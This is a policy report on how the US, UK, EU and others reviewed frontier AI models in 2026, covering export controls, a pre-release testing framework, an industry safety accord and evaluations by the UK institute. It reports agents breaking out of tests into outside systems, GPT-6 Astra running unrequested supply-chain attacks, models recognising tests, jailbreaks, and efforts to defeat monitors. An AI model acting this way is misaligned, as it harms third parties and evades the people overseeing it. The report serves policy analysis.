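CAISI's testing agreements leave the decision to release a model with its developer, but other parts of the US government began to influence that decision in 2026. In June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, and soon afterwards it reportedly asked OpenAI to slow a release. No law required AI models to have official approval, and an executive order also issued in June disclaimed any such requirement.

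### From 90 days to 30

Anthropic made the first restriction itself in April 2026, when it announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes this announcement as a main reason the White House changed course and backed some safety measures. When CAISI signed its three new testing agreements in May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the step a sharp change from the earlier policy of fast innovation without guardrails.

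President Trump was going to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares that draft with the order Trump signed on 2 June. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the final text allows 30. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that the two documents were otherwise practically the same and that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument.

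Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the order of 2 June set up

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a review process. It has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold.
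2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is above the threshold, after consulting other officials. A model above it is a "covered frontier model". Developers can approach the government while a model is still in development to find out whether it qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

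The 30 days in the order are the period before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners. Many news reports described them as the period before public release, which may come later. For example, if a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 31 March and to everyone on 1 May, the government's access could begin on 1 March, two months before public release. The order does not cover what happens if the testers find a serious danger on the thirtieth day.

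The choice of partners probably gives the government more influence than the tests do. Anthropic had decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. Under the order, officials help decide which hospitals, banks and software makers can use a new model to look for weaknesses before criminals get a similar one. A company left off the list has to wait, even though its competitors may already have access.

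The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

Under its final clause, the section does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This limits the powers the section creates, but not those the government already has under other laws, such as export controls. The order also gives companies no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision cannot use the order to challenge it in court. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) concluded that the order was voluntary in form but set up significant institutions and procedures for reviewing models before release.

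### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used an existing power to issue an export-control directive covering Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The date comes from Gioino (2026), *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*.

The Commerce Department and CAISI had reportedly tested Fable before its release, and officials had not told Anthropic to hold it back. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, written a week after the suspension, reconstructs what happened next. Amazon researchers got Fable to disclose flaws in some code and shared their findings with Anthropic. An independent cybersecurity expert considered the findings minor, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the concerns to administration officials during a call scheduled for other reasons. The White House was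 alarmed and asked Amazon to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the NSA reportedly joined the discussions.

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, but they can also stop Americans from using an American product. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so an online service that cannot check every customer's nationality may have to shut out everyone. The AI researcher Joshua Achiam worried that the case would make proof of citizenship a normal step in using software.

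#### What officials were worried about

A week later it was still unclear whether Amazon's finding was serious, or even a jailbreak. Security teams routinely look for flaws in code so they can fix them, and an attacker can make the same request in the same words. Anthropic's later tests with weaker models also suggest that Fable had added little. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, argued that models like these help defenders more than attackers and that shutting them down was reckless.

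The government's motives were just as uncertain. Transformer suggested national security, dislike of Anthropic, or both as possible motives. It also said officials may have objected to Anthropic reportedly expanding Project Glasswing, its programme of restricted access to Mythos, without their permission. Fortune reported that Anthropic had given another 150 organisations access by 2 June. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company had done a poor job of talking to officials whose politics differ from its own.

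Journalist Garrison Lovely suggested a less political explanation, in which senior officials were learning for the first time that nobody has a complete defence against jailbreaks, found this unacceptable, and used the nearest thing they had to an off switch. The involvement of the Treasury and the NSA fits a real security scare, and so does the later pressure on OpenAI, which had better relations with the White House. However, OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a directive, so hostility towards Anthropic may have affected how harshly officials acted even if it didn't start the process.

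#### How the suspension ended

*White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security and then let them back on the market. As part of this work, CAISI checked Anthropic's improved filter. Transformer cites a Politico report that Anthropic and the White House were also developing common benchmarks for judging future jailbreaks. These would measure how far a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, which capabilities it exposes and its practical consequences.

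The suspension led to a repair and the beginnings of a standard, but it may also have made companies more careful about warning each other. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and also develops its own models. If a warning about a competitor's product can reach the White House and get the product suspended, companies have a commercial reason to complain to officials about each other's models, and a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in their own. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing rules would help little here, because they limit what the recipients of a warning may do with it, and Amazon was the sender.

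### OpenAI and the release of GPT-5.6

With OpenAI, the government acted before the release. The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2 July 2026) reports that the administration had asked the company to slow a new model's release while reviews caught up. The article does not name the model, but it was probably GPT-5.6. Forlini reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July after the government had worked closely with the company.

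METR published a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so at least one outside organisation had some access earlier. This does not show that officials chose the first users, because METR often tests models before their public release. It is also unclear how many days the request delayed OpenAI.

The request was much less disruptive than the Fable suspension because no customer had built anything on GPT-5.6 yet. It was also harder for outsiders to notice. A directive that removes a product from the market becomes news within hours, but a two-week launch delay looks the same whether the cause is a government request, a bug or a marketing decision.

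Google was reportedly negotiating over an advanced coding model at the same time. On 21 July, it said it had given the government early access to another model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

Requests like these could in principle get companies to delay releases together, which they cannot manage alone. In the two-company game described earlier, both developers are better off if both wait, and a government can bring this about by asking both. If it asks only one, the other takes the market. Officials negotiated with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google separately in June and July, and each company had to guess whether its competitors were under the same pressure.

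### The unpublished framework of August

The framework that the June order called for was supposed to replace these separate negotiations with a standard process. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that officials wanted benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clearer rules on who gets access in the United States and abroad. They were more concerned about Chinese or Russian military and intelligence services using the models than about harm to consumers.

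The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and reviewed it with companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended the meetings. The White House did not plan to publish the text.

What outsiders know about its terms comes mostly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

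- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. There is no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release.
- During the review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
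- Officials from several agencies carry out the review together.
- Companies should submit models that are close to release instead of early versions.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the limit on employees' access to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use their model during the review. If so, this may be the framework's most important term, because developers use new models internally for weeks or months before release, and testing focused only on the public launch misses the risks of that use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were working with an unreleased model. The limit would also slow down companies that rely on their newest model to write their code, which gives them a reason to stay out of the framework.

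Reviewing nearly finished models means that the testers see roughly what customers will get. It also leaves little time for repairs.

Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. A check before release is more valuable for open models, because their developers cannot fix downloaded copies later. They may have been excluded partly because the open models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which would be unlikely to submit them anyway. American developers of open models could still have taken part. Some fear that the exclusion will hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

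#### Who accepted it

Reports differ on who has joined. Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reported that the White House had not confirmed which companies would take part or whether any had agreed to submit a model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that, as of 12 August, the White House had not announced any agreements under the framework. The companies may have accepted the general terms without promising to submit any particular model, which would fit all three accounts.

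The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The June order classifies the cyber benchmarks but does not require the other parts to be secret. An official told Axios that their being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

The secrecy hurts small developers most. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies without a briefing would face a complicated choice about opting in. A start-up with a strong new coding model would have to decide whether to hand it over under rules it had never read. It could decline without penalty, as The Next Web noted in July, but the Fable case had just shown what could happen to a company whose model alarmed officials after release.

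### The White House Accord of 29 September

By September several developers had reported models that broke out of their tests and into other organisations' systems. The framework did not cover these incidents, because it applied to models about to be released and the incidents had happened during the companies' own evaluations. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which consisted of one page of promises and one page of signatures. The executives were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

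Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign the accord. Nvidia and xAI, which are not members, signed it, so it at least brought xAI into an arrangement with its main competitors.

The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also make sure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
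2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

If an AI agent in a test finds an open internet connection and logs in to a stranger's server, monitoring software should detect and stop it. If the software doesn't, the internal team should discover the gap when it checks the monitoring. If the team also misses it, perhaps because its members helped design the test, an outside auditor may still find it. The board committee then asks whether the company has closed the connection, and it can overrule a manager who would rather not delay a launch.

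All four layers concern whether controls work, and none sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. In that respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which required companies to set one. It is stronger on outside checks, because an auditor who examines a company's systems every year could find faults that a test of one model would miss.

The audits' usefulness depends on details that the accord leaves to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two companies could therefore keep their promise while hiring auditors with very different standards. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could narrow the difference. However, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such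 meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledge in the text that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law, but they do not ask for legislation now. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg told reporters the agreement was a start and not the only thing they would ever do.

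### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, on 4 October, Trump announced a group to coordinate federal policy on AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* connects it with his meeting with the executives. Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is a vice chair.
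- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission.
- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which is in charge of the federal workforce.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Gold (2026) first reported, in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, that the Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from that meeting, which would make the deadline 12 February 2027. The Force also decided to commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, members did not discuss new laws or rules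 at the meeting.

#### Telling companies to report incidents

The Force's leaders warned AI companies that week that late notification, inadequate repairs and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

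This is the closest thing to a general duty to report that the US government has asked AI developers to accept, but the warning came without a rule that defines an incident or sets a deadline, so a company cannot know when its notice is late. An engineer who sees an agent try and fail to bypass an access control might call it a near miss and write it down for the next team meeting, while officials might later call it a breach that the company concealed.

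The Force's membership could also discourage candour. Ferguson is a member, and Ferguson's agency is investigating several AI companies and could use a developer's report of a failure against it. Aviation regulators have often dealt with this problem by protecting people who promptly report their own mistakes. Similar protection for AI developers would probably produce more reports than a threat does, although it would have to exclude companies that knew of a danger and ignored it.

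#### The dates agreed in December

Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. On 3 December, members of the Force met the signatories. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended for Musk's side. The White House then published dates for the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes them from the White House statement, and Reuters' article of the same title gives the same dates.

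| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance with the accord |

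The dates make the accord easier to check. In September, nobody could say that a company without an auditor had broken its promise, because it could still hire one later. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. The last promise is weaker than the others because the companies say only that they "will aim" to have the committee meet by the deadline.

The deadlines fall in a slightly awkward order. Companies hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts in early January may not yet have firm standards to measure the controls against. The committees must first meet by the end of January, 12 days before the Force's report is due. That report can record whether the companies set up the four layers, but it will come too early to show whether the layers work.

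### The case for self-policing, and the case against

Trump's argument for leaving the work to the companies is partly practical. He told reporters that frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. He also praised the self-policing developers had already done, and expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, presents cooperation with industry as a way to both strengthen cybersecurity and keep the American lead.

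The events of 2026 partly support this case, because the government obtained early access, a slower launch and a repaired filter without a new law. House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that AI progress had made an earlier congressional task force's recommendations obsolete.

The reliance on criminal law is less convincing. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. That suits a criminal who uses an AI agent to attack a bank, but it fits poorly when a developer's agent breaks into a company during a badly designed test, because there may be no person who intended the crime.

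Critics think voluntary promises are too weak to counter the pressures on the companies. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. He thinks the race leads to unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation said a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only the technology companies know what is in it.

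Others see too much government power and too few limits on it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors, and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. In late July, before the framework was finished, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that there were already doubts about whether the review was truly voluntary. Five Democratic senators complained in August of an "unpredictable approach". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a frontier AI bill, wants a civilian agency, rather than the national security agencies, to do the work in public view.

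Both complaints describe the events of 2026 fairly well, though they seem to contradict each other. The government had no agreed response when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident with a real victim. A month earlier, it had taken Fable off the market over a finding that at least one expert considered minor. A developer comparing the two cases could reasonably conclude that the government's response depends less on how much harm a model does than on who happens to mention it to the White House.

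Publishing the unclassified parts of the August framework would help with both problems with little risk to security. Companies would know what kind of finding leads to a request, a delay or a suspension, and what they must fix to end it. Outsiders could tell when officials had treated two companies differently or failed to act on a serious danger. The White House could publish these parts immediately, whereas requiring companies to submit their models would take a law.

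## Partnerships with the United Kingdom and other governments

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a much larger budget than CAISI and publishes much more about American models. Like CAISI, it relies on companies to provide models voluntarily. Because the main developers are American, it also depends on the US government letting them provide them. Governments with smaller institutes cooperate with UK AISI and with each other, while the European Union has a binding law.

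### How UK AISI gets models and what it gives back

Major developers give UK AISI access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. OpenAI, Anthropic and others had such agreements by April 2026, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). No British law requires a company to hand over a model. The governing Labour Party's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In December 2025 an opinion piece, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), criticised ministers for still not introducing a bill. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no such bill.

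Government testers can get more access to a model than customers do. In one cyber evaluation, UK AISI switched off the classifiers that filter dangerous cyber requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also reported that the institute gave the AI agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

In return, companies learn about weaknesses in their safeguards and get help fixing them. UK AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

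A criminal group could still spend seven hours looking for a bypass, though, and every system UK AISI had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. In February 2026, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The time a human tester needs to find a jailbreak may therefore overstate how well a model is protected.

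UK AISI also studies how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. In November 2025 it published findings from misalignment tests of three Claude models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5. In July 2026 it described its attempts to defeat the monitors that developers use internally to oversee their models. Such tests help developers because an agent that gets past a weak monitor can misbehave for days before anyone notices. But the institute cannot order a company to fix a fault or delay a release.

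### Safety work alongside investment

The British government wants AI companies to invest in the country as well as submit to tests, and it has sometimes announced both together. In February 2025, it used one press release to rename the institute and announce an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. That September, American technology companies committed £31 billion to British AI infrastructure during President Trump's state visit, according to the government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*. *'Tech Prosperity Deal' Binds UK to US AI Dominance Strategy* (Kirkwood, 2025) lists the individual commitments.

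| Company | Safety work with UK AISI | Economic commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Voluntary work on model security; joint research on data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in a model's training data | Agreement of February 2025 on AI and economic growth |
| Google DeepMind | Research memorandum of December 2025 | Google's investment of £5 billion over two years; advice on how scientists can use AI |
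| Microsoft | Partnership of May 2026 on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience | £22 billion for AI infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Voluntary work on model security | The Stargate UK computing project, with the British company Nscale and Nvidia |

The economic commitments are much easier to measure than the safety ones. Microsoft and Google together promised £27 billion of the £31 billion, and anyone can later check whether the data centres exist. A research partnership can become inactive without an obvious breach. As in the United States, memorandums of understanding normally have no legal force.

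Kirkwood argues that the deals embed American companies in British public infrastructure and let them shape national strategy. This dependence also weakens the government's position when a company withholds a model, because that company may be building a data centre that ministers have just celebrated.

### Two evaluations of 2026

#### Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute ran two kinds of cyber test on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In one kind, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of text that proves it succeeded. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

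The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, like the one later used to test Kimi K3. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

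With ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts in May. A rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. However, the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

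The simulated company had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. This result is more worrying for a small firm with unpatched servers than for a bank with a security team on duty all night.

#### GPT-6 Astra

In September UK AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stays within the limits of a task by looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people trust and download. The tests were simulated, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government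 tests* (2026).

OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite trend. In Astra's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding called OpenAI's comparison of the two generations "unintentionally comical".

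Both results could be right, because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas in a difficult hacking task an attack on a third party may look like a short cut. A more skilled model will also complete some attacks that a weaker one would start and abandon, so part of the increase may reflect ability rather than greater willingness to break the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which limits what its results show. The same problem affects UK AISI's figures, since a model that recognises a simulation might treat an attack as harmless.

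Customers cannot assume that a model will behave well on security work because it behaves well on everyday work. OpenAI's tests alone would not have shown this.

UK AISI has itself had trouble keeping agents within scope. It reported that agents went beyond their limits in 10 of 122 runs of an earlier cyber evaluation with live internet access, and that some of their actions were directed at real people and organisations. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. It had told the agents which systems were off limits but had not fully explained how they could use the internet, and it thinks this may have contributed. Developers who lend the institute models without filters need to know that it can contain them, and in October it published an account of its new security measures and the work still to do.

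### When Washington asked to go first

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only, and UK AISI was not among them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The article also cites a Financial Times report that American testing organisations got access and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported that the company had declined to submit the model.

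UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a parliamentary committee a milder account. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model, but that UK AISI could still test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. For example, it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

Later that month Politico reported a likely reason for the change. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" because the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly,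 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Which institute tests first matters mainly because companies may not wait for both. If a US review comes first and takes 30 days, the maximum under the June order, the developer could release the model the next day. British testers would then get no time with it before customers do, even though nobody had formally refused them access. This could also harm American users, because a second team sometimes finds a flaw that the first one missed.

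British ministers negotiated for several weeks with the US government and the companies. The talks continued at a gathering of AI leaders in Scotland and at the United Nations, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan was confident about access but warned that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

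His announcement did not make clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed full access. The only model he named came from Google, which the reported White House request had not mentioned.

*UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, in The Business Times, noted that the dispute also raised doubts about whether Britain's light-touch, cooperative model is strong enough. A law could make pre-release testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have done little in the case of Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic was not offering that model outside the United States. A company facing a British testing requirement and a conflicting American request could also stay out of the British market temporarily.

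### Access for other governments

G7 leaders had discussed the same problem in June, days after American export controls cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer reported that they considered a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee their countries access to advanced models. The partners would be countries, rather than organisations as in the US executive order of 2 June.

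A guarantee like this would be worth little unless it came from the US government. If Anthropic promised Canada access and the US then imposed export controls, Anthropic would have to break its promise. The scheme would also need to cover timing, since the September request was about who tests a model first.

Britain has tried to build an alternative based on its own expertise. In April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters, she said the evaluation of Mythos had made many governments want to learn from UK AISI. Britain signed a memorandum with Australia in May and issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

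Under the Australian memorandum, the two countries' institutes share information about frontier capabilities, work on common evaluation methods and exchange research findings. The memorandum also allows staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. These are safety provisions, but they put no duty on any developer. Australia's benefit depends on what UK AISI is allowed to share, because the most useful findings about an unreleased model are usually confidential. An agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI could give Australia such findings directly, though only for that company's models.

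#### The international network of institutes

The wider forum for this cooperation is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The new name omits the word "safety", as do the new names of the British and American institutes.

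The network's members compare methods and sometimes run tests together. In a joint exercise that UK AISI reported in July 2025, members tested AI agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice for evaluations.

This work is useful because two competent institutes can get different results from the same model. Mythos Preview kept making progress on the simulated networks up to the 100-million-token limit. If one institute had stopped it at 10 million tokens and another at 100 million, the first could have reported that the model was much less dangerous. A government that read only the first report might have allowed weaker safeguards. Institutes can avoid this confusion by agreeing on a limit, or at least publishing the one they used.

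Shared testing methods do not give a government access to unreleased models, though. Without that access, even an institute with excellent tests can examine only models that are already on the market or available to download.

### The European Union's binding law

The European Union relies less on goodwill because its AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail on how to meet these duties.

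Signing the code is voluntary, but every developer that offers its models in the EU has to obey the AI Act. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while companies that refuse to sign have to show this some other way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Fines of that size could outweigh the gain from releasing a model early if companies expect the Commission to impose them.

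The Act does not make companies submit each new model to a public institute before release. UK AISI may therefore see a model earlier than the Commission does, which makes the British arrangement better suited to finding a fault before launch. But the Commission has much stronger powers if the developer breaks the rules, so it is better equipped to deal with a company that won't cooperate.

*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported in September that leading companies were asking for industry-led safety standards in Europe too. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practice, developed alongside government oversight, could keep up with cyber risks and avoid a "race to the bottom". They have a point about speed, since the code is already older than most of the models it covers. But the companies' influence over a standard matters more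 when meeting it counts as evidence of legal compliance.

### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that he would use it to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" on AI, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported.

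10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

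The second and third guardrails would make the biggest difference to arrangements between companies and governments. An agreed reporting duty could have shortened the delay in Australia's Medicare case, and a right of inspection would have helped UK AISI with Mythos 5.1. Neither guardrail yet includes a deadline, a definition of an incident or a rule about which country's experts may carry out the checks.

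Burnham based his warning on a letter from UK AISI. The institute wrote that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the institute found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

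UK AISI also warned that companies may use some of their strongest models internally without ever releasing them, so tests tied to a public launch would miss these models, according to a summary of the letter by the business magazine Inc. Russia. The institute planned to publish draft standards within weeks on monitoring models, managing risk and being open about automated AI research. These standards would also be voluntary.

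Burnham will need the agreement of both the United States and China. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek account of a Politico report, describes the American administration as resisting international regulation. Few people knew what form the compact would take, and British officials expected to begin with private talks rather than a major announcement at the G20 meeting in Miami. One person familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition would be easier to assemble, but the compact would lose much of its value if the main developers' home governments stayed out.

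### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest of these arrangements involves companies more directly than governments. In September 2026 King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises international discussions, then ran confidential talks that led to ten principles. It published them on 4 December. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped develop the principles. Microsoft and Amazon also sent executives to the launch at Buckingham Palace, according to The National.

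The principles describe AI as an essential engine of progress and call for prudence with frontier AI. Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans should always stay in control. The Associated Press reported that the text also mentions "potential existential risks". Other principles concern fulfilling work, education, the environment and sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly.

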